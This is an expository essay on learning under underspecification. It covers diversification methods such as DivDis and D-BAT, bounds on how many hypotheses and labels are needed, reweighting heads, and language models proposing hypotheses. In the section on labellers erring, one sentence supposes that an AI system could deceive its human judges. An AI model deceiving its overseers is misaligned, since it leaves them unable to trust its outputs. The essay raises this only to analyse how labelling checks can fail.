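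Far fewer hypotheses are needed when fewer rules are possible. On the square with hump and greenness as its coordinates, the straight lines that fit the source data range from the horizontal background rule to the vertical animal rule. As a line rotates from the first to the second, the share of the square where it disagrees with the background rule rises from zero to half. The possible rules therefore form a single path, and if K lines are spaced evenly along it, every possible rule is within an error of 1/(4K) of at least one of them. The best of three lines is guaranteed to be at least about 92% accurate, and the best of 20 nearly 99%.

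This helps explain why 20 linear heads were enough for Lee and colleagues to span the straight boundaries in their toy problem. Only the horizontal and vertical lines are statistically independent on this square, so 20 heads can't all satisfy the DivDis penalty, but training still spread them out between those two lines. If every labelling of the target points were possible, 20 heads would cover almost none of the labellings. Whether K is large enough therefore depends on which rules the network is likely to learn.

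### Different rules that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that training hypotheses to differ isn't enough to guarantee that one of a few dozen will be close to the truth. For n target examples with two possible labels, they construct 2n − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the examples and none is more than 50% accurate.

Four photographs are enough to show how this works. Write 0 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", and suppose that all four photographs show cows, so the true labelling is 0000. Now consider these seven rules:

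0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001

Any two of the seven rules differ on at least two photographs. But 1111 is wrong about every photograph, and each of the others is wrong about two. Together with 0000, the seven rules form a Hadamard code, a set of strings that engineers use to send messages because the strings are hard to confuse with each other.

The construction also works when the photographs aren't all of cows. If the second photograph shows a camel, the true labelling is 0100, and we can swap 0 and 1 in the second place of every rule. This leaves the number of differences between any two rules unchanged, so each of the seven still labels at most half the photographs correctly.

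We can make the code longer by writing each of the eight strings twice, once followed by itself and once followed by its opposite. This gives 16 strings of length 8, any two of which differ in at least four places. Repeating this step gives 127 different but useless rules for 64 photographs.

The construction works only for certain numbers of examples, although the published statement for two labels doesn't mention this. According to the formula, three photographs allow five rules, any two of which differ on at least two photographs. This is impossible, because the eight possible labellings can be sorted into four pairs whose members differ only on the first photograph, and any five rules would include both members of some pair. For more than two labels, Benoit and colleagues do state that the number of labels must be prime and the number of examples must be a power of that prime. Their result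 for that case therefore doesn't cover Office-Home, which has 65 categories, because 65 isn't prime.

The Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, implies that if every two rules in a set agree on no more than half of n examples, the set contains at most 2n rules. For 100 photographs the limit is 200 rules, but guaranteeing 90% accuracy takes at least 10¹⁶. A set of hypotheses that differ this much from each other therefore can't come close to covering every labelling.

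This result shows that disagreement alone can't explain DivDis's success on Waterbirds-CC. But it proves only that these seven rules exist, and training might never find them or others like them.

In practice, more diverse hypotheses can also cover less. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that finds the category a fact belongs to. In a pilot, prompting for diverse hypotheses made them overlap less, but they were individually worse and together found fewer of the right categories.

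### What happened when researchers trained more

Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra hypotheses could make up for a less suitable network. For each method and dataset, they took the network that came second in their comparison and raised K from 2 to 5. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. The DivDis figures are for the best head, and the D-BAT figures are for the newest model alone.

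| Method and dataset | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds-CC | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| DivDis, Waterbirds-CC | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, Office-Home | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

None of these changes is a meaningful gain. The largest was on Waterbirds-CC, where DivDis gained 2.3 points from a third head, but the two-head result had a standard deviation of 10.3 points across three runs. On Office-Home, D-BAT's third model was 0.7 points better than its second. On the stacked digits and photographs, changing K didn't make up for a target set whose spurious ratio suited the method badly.

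With a perfect selector, adding a D-BAT model can't make the best one worse, because the earlier models stay unchanged. But adding a DivDis head can harm the others, since they all share a network. On Office-Home, the best DivDis head lost 2.8 points as the number of heads, K, rose from 2 to 5.

D-BAT also has a particular problem with a third model when there are only two labels. Suppose the first model is certain that a target image shows a camel, and the second is certain that it shows a cow. The third has to agree with one of them. If it gives "camel" a probability of p, its two penalties add up to

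$$-\log(1-p) - \log p$$

This sum is smallest at p = 1/2, so the penalties push the third model towards giving both labels equal probability. That may explain the drop from 57.1% to 45.0% in the table. It would also be a good reason to train only one extra model on two-label tasks and keep larger ensembles for tasks with more labels, as Pagliardini and colleagues did. Office-Home has 65 categories, so a third model can easily disagree with both of the others, but adding one still brought almost no improvement.

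When Benoit and colleagues raised the number of DivDis heads (K) towards 64 on Waterbirds-CC with a pretrained ResNet50, the worst-group accuracy of the best head fell. Their preliminary explanation is that with more than about eight heads, training doesn't minimise the diversity penalty well, because the penalty is an average over all pairs. Two heads make one pair, but 64 heads make 2,016, so a pair of identical heads adds only 1/2,016 as much to the average. They suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. The decline is therefore evidence against this way of training many heads, but little evidence about whether there were additional useful hypotheses to find.

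### Tasks with more than two features

Waterbirds-CC is built around two features, the bird and the background, so a third hypothesis can add little. The collages are a better test because they have four predictive blocks. The table compares different numbers of hypotheses on the small collages. Its last row gives a rough ceiling for each block by showing how well a network does when only that block predicts the label in training.

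| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Input gradients, 8 models | 99.5% | 70.0% | 56.3% | 50.9% |
| Input gradients, 16 models | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| One predictive block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four DivDis heads were more accurate than two on every block. On the larger collages, going from two heads to four also raised accuracy by 9.1 points on house numbers and 7.4 points on clothing, but lowered it by 1.1 points on the digit. Doubling the number of gradient models improved accuracy on every block too. In the originally published results, however, doubling improved accuracy on clothing and photographs but lowered it on house numbers from 82.1% to 72.1%.

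Lee and colleagues conclude that using the correct number of heads is crucial. They could choose four because they knew the collages had four blocks, but someone with a new set of medical scans doesn't know how many features predict the diagnosis. The four heads also didn't match up neatly with the four blocks, since the best head for the photograph was only 3.4 points better than guessing.

Extra hypotheses help only if the network can make them different. When the gradient models shared most of their weights, they learned nothing useful about any block except the digit, whether there were 16 or 32 of them.

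The strongest evidence for large K comes from *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024). They trained up to 50 models on ImageNet and pushed them to disagree on training images that were hard for the ensemble, so they didn't need a separate target set. To save compute, they compared one random pair of models at each step instead of all 1,225 pairs. They tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. A single model scored 37.9%, while averaging the predictions of diversified models scored 43.0% with five models and 50.6% with 50.

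This is compatible with the flat results for K from 2 to 5, because Rubinstein and colleagues averaged predictions, which can help even when no individual model is much better than before, whereas Benoit and colleagues looked for one good hypothesis. Results from language models are also mixed. Raising K to 4 and 5 helped the search agent in *Explore Before Committing* (2026), but in *HypoSpace* (2025), sampling three times as many answers as there were valid hypotheses didn't reliably recover more of them.

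Extra hypotheses also require more selection labels, but the number needed grows only logarithmically with K. For a method that selects one hypothesis, training a few too many is probably a smaller mistake than training one too few, as long as training can still keep them distinct.

### Copies count as votes

When someone averages the hypotheses instead of selecting one, K also affects how much each rule counts. Suppose that, for a cow on sand, a background head gives "camel" a probability of 0.9 and an animal head gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, a tie. Adding a third head that nearly copies the background head raises the average to about 0.63, and the answer becomes "camel". The background rule now counts twice, even though the third head adds no new information about the photograph.

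Near-copies are common when nothing makes the models differ. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, which introduced the input-gradient penalty, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained 32 models on the collages without the penalty and repeated this five times. Every model relied only on the digit. Adding one model that relied on the photograph would give that rule one vote in 33, even though the source data support both rules equally.

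Selecting a single hypothesis by its accuracy on labelled target images avoids this problem, because a second copy of the background rule has the same accuracy as the first and doesn't make the rule more likely to be selected. The copy still uses up one of the K places.

Labels can also correct the weights in an average, since a few reliable labels are enough to overcome odds of 31 to 1. The number of copies therefore matters most when people average the hypotheses without labels.

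Philosophers know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, which says that alternatives should get equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one. Keynes named the principle in the book that Lee and colleagues cite in support of spreading belief. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide the alternatives. If the alternatives are the animal rule and the background rule, each gets one half. If we divide the background rule into one rule about the ground's colour and another about its texture, the animal rule gets one third. If we instead divide the animal rule into rules about the hump, the neck and the legs, those three together get three quarters.

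Keynes recognised the problem and proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that can't be split into further alternatives of the same kind. For 100 target photographs, those alternatives are the 2¹⁰⁰ complete labellings. But giving them all the same probability is the even weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem, under which learning is impossible. Equal weights are useful only after someone has grouped the labellings into a smaller number of rules, and the grouping largely determines the answer.

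In DivDis, the diversity measure does part of this grouping. Someone who averages the hypotheses can at least check how many different answers they give. Rubinstein and colleagues did this for five models that shared a frozen network and differed only in their last two layers, trained from different random seeds. On slightly distorted ImageNet images, the five models gave 1.09 different answers per image on average, so averaging them was close to counting one hypothesis five times.

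## What do the labels that choose between hypotheses assume?

Selection labels are mostly evidence, but they lead to a good choice only if the labeller is right about the images on which the hypotheses disagree and at least one of the hypotheses is worth choosing.

### Three ways to choose a head

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a head in DivDis. Their default, active querying, ranks each target image $x$ by the total distance between the heads' predictions,

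$$\sum_{i<j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$$

and a person labels the images at the top of the list. If one head gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the distance is 0.9. If they give it 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is only 0.2. The ranking therefore favours images on which the heads are both opposed and confident. It relies on someone who can label these contentious images correctly.

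The person can instead label randomly chosen target images. This takes more labels, but the person can label them before training because the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads. On the stacked digits and photographs, one label from the top of the ranked list was enough to find the better head, while random selection worked with 32 labels.

The third option is to inspect heat maps of the regions each head relies on. Lee and colleagues present this as needing only the training data. Yet they could pick the right head for the stacked images only because "we know that the true predictive feature is the CIFAR image". That knowledge isn't in the source data, and someone who has it already knows the answer that selection is supposed to provide, so they could cover the digit in every training image and train a single network.

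With ordinary photographs, removing every background would take a lot of work, so inspecting two heads may still save effort. Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the comparison using the outlines that annotators have already drawn around objects in some image collections. That replaces the person's knowledge with an assumption that the label depends on the outlined object. Heat maps show only which parts of an image influence a head's prediction, so a head that relies on an animal's colour and one that relies on its shape could produce the same map.

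### How many labels a choice needs

We can calculate how many random labels are enough. Suppose there are $K$ heads, and the best one's error rate on the target distribution is lower than the second best's by a gap Δ. Someone correctly labels $m$ images drawn independently at random. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a head's measured error rate $\hat{l}$ is likely to be from its true error rate $l$:

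$$\Pr\big[|\hat{l} - l| > \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

If every measured rate is within Δ/2 of the true one, the best head still comes out best, apart from a possible tie at the very edge. The choice can therefore go wrong only if some head's measurement is off by about Δ/2 or more. Setting ε = Δ/2 and adding up the probabilities for all $K$ heads gives a total of at most $2Ke^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If we are willing to accept a failure probability of δ, we set this total equal to δ and solve for $m$:

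$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2K - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

Lee and colleagues give this formula in an appendix. The formula is right, but in the proof they call the event of a wrong choice a "superset" of the event that some measurement is far off, when it should be a subset.

The table uses a failure probability of 5% and a gap of 0.2.

| Hypotheses to choose from | Random labels needed by the formula |
|---|---|
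| 2 heads | about 219 |
| 20 heads | about 334 |
| All 2¹⁰⁰ labellings of 100 photographs | about 3,650 |

In the last row, the actual gap between the best labelling and the next best is 0.01, because they differ on one photograph. But the same argument guarantees a choice whose error rate is within Δ of the best, so we can treat 0.2 as a tolerance. Even with a tolerance this large, the formula requires more than 36 times as many labels as there are photographs. Someone who labelled each photograph once would know all the answers and would not need the hypotheses.

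Going from 2 heads to 20 adds only 115 labels because the formula depends on the logarithm of $K$. So few labels are enough here only because the network, the diversity measure and the target set have already reduced a vast number of possible labellings to a few heads.

The formula also overestimates the number of labels needed, which helps explain how DivDis manages with 16. With two heads, only images on which they disagree can help choose between them. If the heads are independent and each labels half of the images "camel", they disagree on half of the target set. An overall accuracy gap of 0.2 then becomes a gap of 0.4 on the disputed half, where the better head is right 70% of the time. For labels drawn at random from that half, the formula gives about 55. An exact calculation, with a coin toss to settle ties, shows that 16 are enough to pick the better head 95% of the time.

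However, DivDis labels the most disputed images rather than a random sample of the disputed ones, and the formula doesn't cover that. Suppose two heads disagree on 200 of 1,000 target images. Head A is right on 12 of the 16 most disputed images but on only 60 of the other 184. If DivDis labels those 16, it keeps head A, although head B is right on 128 of the 200. Every label is correct, so the mistake comes from assuming that the most disputed images are typical of the others on which the heads disagree.

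### Query by committee

The idea of asking for labels where hypotheses disagree dates from *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and then requesting the label they disagree on most. It showed for two toy problems that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels requested. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) extended the result to a broader class of problems.

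Choosing which points to label can help a learner narrow down the answer much faster. Suppose a threshold lies between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether it is above or below a given point. If the learner always picks the midpoint of the remaining interval, each label halves the interval, so its length after ten labels is 1/1,024. With ten labels at random points, the expected length is 1/6.

Freund and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the labels containing no errors and the true rule coming from a prior that the learner knows. For each new example, their algorithm draws two rules at random from that prior, restricted to rules that fit the labels so far, and requests a label if the two disagree. Any rule to which the prior gives weight can therefore be drawn until a label contradicts it. DivDis, by contrast, keeps the same heads throughout selection, so labels can't add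 a rule that training missed.

They also show that informative questions can be the wrong ones to ask. Suppose day and night photographs are equally common and each kind has its own hidden threshold. A learner could use all ten labels on the day threshold. Each answer would halve the set of possible rules, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can be expected to do. But those labels would give no information about the night threshold. If the learner predicted with a randomly chosen rule that fits its labels, it would misclassify about one photograph in six. Five labels on each threshold would reduce that to about one in 100.

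Query by committee avoids this problem because it screens examples that arrive at random, which continue to include photographs of both kinds. DivDis instead ranks the whole target set, so if night photographs happen to produce slightly less confident disagreements, they may never reach the top of the list.

Real examples are also easier to label than constructed ones. Freund and colleagues recount that in 1992 Baum and Lang tried to train a network on handwritten characters using an algorithm that constructed images for a person to label. Many of these images contained no recognisable character. DivDis requires labels only for real target images, but the images on which its hypotheses disagree most may still be the hardest to label.

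### When labellers err on the disputed images

Suppose the animal rule classifies every photograph in a large target set correctly, and the background rule classifies 90% of them correctly. The labellers work from thumbnails in which the ground is easier to see than the animal. They correctly label all the photographs on which the two rules agree, but mislabel 80% of those on which the rules disagree, calling a cow on sand a camel.

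Their labels are 92% accurate overall, but the background rule matches 98% of them and the animal rule matches only 92%. Even if they labelled the whole target set, their labels would select the background rule.

Collecting more labels on the disputed photographs makes this outcome more certain.

| Labels on disputed photographs | Chance of choosing the background rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 94% |
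| 15 | 99.6% |

A person who trusted the labels too much would also become extremely confident in the wrong rule. If they believed that labels were wrong only 5% of the time, independently of each other, each label would multiply the odds by 19 in favour of the rule it matched. In a typical batch of 15, 12 labels would match the background rule and 3 the animal rule, so a person who started with even odds would end up favouring the background rule by 19⁹, or about 320 billion, to one.

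The usual checks on labelling could easily miss the problem. A test on ordinary photographs would find no errors, and two labellers would often agree because the same thumbnails misled both. If an AI system deceived its human judges, they could err in the same way. A better check would use evidence whose errors have different causes, such as the full-size photographs or, for a disputed X-ray, a later scan of the same patient. A few such checks on disputed cases would help more than many extra labels based on the thumbnails.

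### When the right rule is missing

Selection can't recover a rule that no head has learned, so Benoit and colleagues call training the most critical stage and assume a perfect selector in their experiments. This sensibly isolates training, but it makes the accuracies they report after selection an upper limit on what a person with a few labels could get from the same hypotheses.

Labels on disputed images don't reliably show when every head is bad. If there are two possible labels and two heads disagree on all 16 labelled images, exactly one head is right on each image. The winning head must therefore get at least 8 right, even if neither has learned anything about animals. It might get 11 or 12 right by luck and seem reasonably accurate.

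A random sample is much better for checking whether a hypothesis is close to the true rule. In the test on CIFAR-10 categories, the hypothesis that DivDis found was 57.3% accurate. With 100 random labels, the standard error of that accuracy is about 5 percentage points, small enough to show that the hypothesis isn't close to the true rule. So it makes sense to label some target images at random even when active querying chooses the head.

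### Reweighting the heads

Instead of keeping one head, a person can use labels to decide how much each head counts in an average. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. Each of the $K$ heads starts with a weight of $1/K$. After some labels have come in, the weight of head $k$ is

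$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

where $L_k$ is the number of labelled examples that head $k$ got wrong. Each mistake therefore divides a head's weight by $e$, or about 2.7, relative to a head that got the same example right. Bayes' rule would give the same update for labels that are wrong 27% of the time, so HyRe is quite cautious about trusting each label.

The general form of the update makes the prior visible:

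$$\text{new weight} \propto e^{-\text{loss}} \times \text{starting weight}$$

HyRe's equal starting weights are a prior over the heads. Lee, Williams and colleagues cite a proof that HyRe's reweighting rule is the only coherent way to update beliefs from a loss function. But the proof takes the loss and the starting weights as given, so it doesn't justify starting with equal weights.

The choice of starting weights matters when some heads are near-copies. With 32 background heads and one animal head, equal weights give the animal rule about 3% of the total. The animal rule then needs four correct labels in its favour to outweigh the background rule. If each rule started with half of the total weight, one label would be enough. Without any labels, the starting weights alone determine the answer.

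Lee, Williams and colleagues tested HyRe mainly on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. People want different things from an answer, so several scoring rules can be reasonable interpretations of the same training data. The researchers added 100 heads to a small reward model and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of datasets in which the model picks the better of two answers.

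| Method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% |
| HyRe, 1 label per dataset | 86.5% |
| HyRe, 5 labels per dataset | 88.5% |
| HyRe, 10 labels per dataset | 89.7% |
| Best single head, chosen using the test answers | 91.8% |
| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1% |

Ten labels recovered a useful part of the heads' potential benefit, but a perfect selector would have done 2.1 points better. Assuming a perfect selector, as Benoit and colleagues do, can therefore overstate how well real labels would work. The last two rows also show that a weighted average of the heads can do better than any single head. Reweighting can reach some rules that no single head represents, provided that they are mixtures of the heads.

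HyRe still can't reach a rule outside those mixtures. On four datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real changes in conditions, it did no better than weighting the heads equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads didn't cover the behaviour these datasets required. They describe HyRe as most useful when people disagree about what they prefer and less useful when the inputs have changed. Diversification methods mostly try to handle changed inputs.

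Choosing disputed examples to label also helped less here than it did for DivDis. In a separate comparison on RewardBench, weighting the heads equally gave 84.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 85.3% after one random label and 84.3% after one label chosen because confident heads disagreed on it. After 40 labels, random selection reached 88.8% and selection by disagreement reached 89.0%.

The damage a bad label can do depends on how the update counts mistakes. HyRe counts each mistake as 1, however confident the head was. The researchers also tried cross-entropy, a standard loss that grows without limit as a head becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts the label, so a single wrong label can almost eliminate a good head. On one dataset about questions a chatbot shouldn't answer, ten labels gave 71.3% accuracy with simple counting and 62.3% with cross-entropy. Simple counting limits the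 harm from an occasional bad label, but it doesn't help when most labels on disputed examples are wrong in the same direction.

### Starting from the majority's answers

The starting weights can also be unequal. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method for choosing among existing models with few labels. CODA adds up the models' predictions for each unlabelled example and provisionally treats the most popular answer as correct. It then sets a prior for how good each model is by combining the model's agreement with these provisional answers and a weaker general assumption about accuracy. After that, it repeatedly selects for labelling the example whose label is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is best.

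On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best. Kay and colleagues also compared methods by the total accuracy they lost over the first 100 labels by picking a model worse than the best one, and CODA lost the least on 18 tasks. CODA did significantly worse early in labeling when they removed the consensus-based part of its prior.

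But CODA lost 6.1 times as much as random labelling on CoLA, a language task, and 2.3 times as much on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. In both, one answer was much more common than the other, but CODA assumed a more even split. After about 70 labels on CoLA, it chose a model that gave the same answer to every example.

A prior based on consensus makes sense when most of the models are good and make different mistakes. It suits underspecified data poorly, because many models may have learned the same spurious feature. With 32 background detectors and one animal detector, the most popular answer follows the background on every disputed photograph, so CODA would start by treating the animal detector as the worst model. With two opposed heads, the provisional answer comes from the more confident head. Equal weights are safer for hypotheses trained to disagree, as long as near-copies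 share a single weight.

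## What happens when a language model proposes the hypotheses?

Someone with a few observations can ask a language model for many explanations of them, discard those that the observations contradict, and gather more evidence to choose among the rest. These stages are the same as in DivDis, but each hypothesis is a sentence, a formula or a diagram instead of a trained head.

The preference among hypotheses now comes from the model's output distribution. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the model proposes hypothesis $h$ given a prompt containing the observations. Checking removes the proposals that don't fit, but it doesn't change the relative frequencies of the rest. If the model is 50 times as likely to propose one valid hypothesis as another, the first will appear about 50 times as often in the checked list. This distribution isn't strictly a prior, because the prompt contains the data,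 but training fixed how the model responds to any such prompt before anyone collected those data.

This preference is often useful. Given written descriptions of the five labelled photographs, a model would probably propose "camels have humps" many times before it proposed rule 5, which classifies animals by background except for humpless animals on sand by day. But the model may rarely propose the true explanation.

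### Counting what a model misses

*HypoSpace*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures this with three tasks small enough for a program to list every valid hypothesis. In the first, the model is told which parts of a system respond when one of them is disturbed, and it proposes a diagram of causal arrows. In the second, it is given a top view of which grid squares hold blocks, and it proposes the height of each stack. If three squares are occupied and each stack can have one, two or three blocks, 3³ = 27 structures fit the view. In the third, it is told whether each of two parents has a trait and whether their offspring has it, and it proposes a logical formula relating the offspring's trait to the parents'.

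Each model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses, and it gets three scores. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. If there are ten valid hypotheses and a model's ten proposals are all valid but include only three different ones, the model scores 100% for validity and 30% for both uniqueness and recovery.

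The table gives recovery in the hardest of the three original settings for each task.

| Model | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Gene formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 98.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 95.1% | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | 85.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 48.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.0% |

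The top five models date from 2025 and the other two from 2024, so current models may well do better. The top three nearly reached the maximum on the first two tasks, so they were also tested on larger versions. With 160 valid causal diagrams, recovery fell to 71.2% for GPT-5, 72.4% for Gemini and 57.7% for Grok-4. With 125 block structures, it ranged from 64.8% to 79.2%. Every proposal was still valid, so all three models would have received perfect scores on a test that checked only correctness.

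The low scores on gene formulas are harder to interpret. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 different rules for predicting the offspring's trait. *HypoSpace* treats formulas as the same only if they differ by simple rearrangements. "Both parents have the trait" and "it is false that either parent lacks the trait" therefore count as two hypotheses, although they make identical predictions. Counting them separately makes sense for a biologist who wants to know the mechanism, but someone who only wants predictions needs just one of them.

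### A preference for simple hypotheses

Many of the models proposed simple hypotheses too often. In the hardest causal task, 93% of GPT-4o's valid diagrams had three arrows or fewer. The figure was 47% for the three models that recovered nearly every diagram, so the true share must be close to that. Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of these simpler diagrams but only 36% of the more complex ones. On the hardest gene task, GPT-5 recovered 68% of the formulas with up to three logical operators, but no model recovered any with four or five. Some of those longer formulas probably make the same predictions as shorter ones, so the causal diagrams are better evidence that favoring simple hypotheses leaves out real alternatives.

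Making the output more random didn't reliably help. The researchers also tried stratified decoding, which asks for hypotheses of one size at a time, such as formulas with no operators, then one, then two. On the gene task, this raised overall recovery for four of the seven models. GPT-4o improved the most, from 5.1% to 14.1%, but recovery fell by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5 and 19.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The percentages imply 78 valid formulas, of which 29 had more than three operators. With stratified decoding, Grok-4 found five of those 29, up from none, three other models found one each, and the remaining three still found none.

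Stratified decoding also used information that would be unavailable in a real investigation. The researchers divided the proposals among sizes in proportion to the number of valid hypotheses of each size, which they knew from the complete list. Without that list, an investigator would have to guess how complex the true explanation is likely to be, which is a prior over complexity.

### How uneven probabilities limit a search

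*HypoSpace* includes a bound on how many hypotheses a model can be expected to find. It assumes that every proposal is valid and an independent draw from $p$. A hypothesis fails to appear in $N$ draws with probability $(1-p(h))^N$, so the expected number of distinct hypotheses is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] = \sum_h \left(1 - (1-p(h))^N\right)$$

Each term is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. It also can't exceed $N\,p(h)$, the average number of times that $h$ appears. Suppose $k$ favoured hypotheses have a total probability of $a$. Using the first limit for those and the second for all the others, whose probabilities add up to $1-a$, gives

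$$\mathbb{E}[C_N] \le k + N(1-a)$$

If the model gives 10 favoured hypotheses a total probability of 0.99, then 1,000 samples contain at most 10 + 10 = 20 distinct hypotheses on average. If 1,000 hypotheses are valid, that is 2% of them. If the other 990 share the remaining 1% equally, each comes up about once in 99,000 samples, and a hypothesis with probability zero never comes up.

This bound depends on how unevenly the model chooses, whereas the earlier bound for trained heads depended on how many labellings were possible. It applies best when the same prompt is sent repeatedly. In the experiments, the prompts also contained the model's earlier proposals, which made it easier to avoid repeats. Even a model that gave 27 structures equal probability would find only about 64% of them on average in 27 independent draws, yet GPT-5 found 98.8%. Showing a model its earlier proposals can therefore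 get around the bound, although the results with 125 and 160 hypotheses suggest that this works less well for longer lists.

### Do language models follow Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, simpler explanations are better. Sun and Saparov (2025) report in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* that models often fail to find the simplest explanation. This seems to conflict with the preference for simple hypotheses.

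They wrote puzzles about invented kinds of creature. In one, Amy, Jerry and Pamela are all "dalpists" and all "rainy", so the simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it exactly matches the simplest explanation. A third score measures how often the answer reuses each of its hypotheses. In one example, the best answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. A worse answer has five hypotheses used ten times in total, an average of two uses each, so it scores 2/3.

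All the models did well when one hypothesis was missing and the creatures formed a shallow hierarchy. When several hypotheses were missing, adding one more level to the hierarchy cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all but one model. On the deepest hierarchies, models still found a valid explanation at least 20% of the time but very rarely found the simplest one. A later revision added GPT-5.4, which did better than older models, but it also found a valid explanation more often than the simplest one.

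The errors help reconcile the two findings, because they show how a model can prefer simple hypotheses and still produce a needlessly complicated explanation. Models sometimes repeated the observations as their own explanation, or added an unnecessary rule for a subgroup. "Amy is rainy", "Jerry is rainy" and "Pamela is rainy" are each very simple, but together they make a longer explanation than one general rule. *HypoSpace* measures the size of each hypothesis separately, while Sun and Saparov penalise an explanation that uses too many hypotheses.

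In these puzzles the simplest explanation is correct by design, but it may not be correct for the cow and camel photographs. The preference for simple explanations also depends on training. When Sun and Saparov trained a small model on similar puzzles, it found the simplest explanation 11 percentage points more often on the shallowest hierarchies and 1.5 points more often on the deepest.

### Asking several models

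Using several language models could produce hypotheses that one would miss, if they don't all miss the same ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

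That two models come from different developers is therefore weak evidence that they make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. If $N$ estimates have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of

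$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59. By this formula, 30 such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Someone who selects a hypothesis needs only one good proposal, so correlated errors do less harm than they do in a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a person with reliable evidence about each answer could have done much better than the vote.

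Selection still fails when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents 17 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that low correlations between pairs don't rule out gaps shared by the whole group.

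Proposing explanations is more open-ended than answering such questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 questions that had many reasonable answers and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Pairs of different models had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not give real diversity.

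Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8, a threshold the original study used as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so answering the same question does not explain all of the similarity.

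They also reexamined that study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time seemed to fall into two groups. In their own sample of 750 such metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, while many other comparisons appeared only rarely. Uneven distributions like this make the bound on distinct hypotheses so low. Rewording the prompts made the most common idea less frequent but didn't significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

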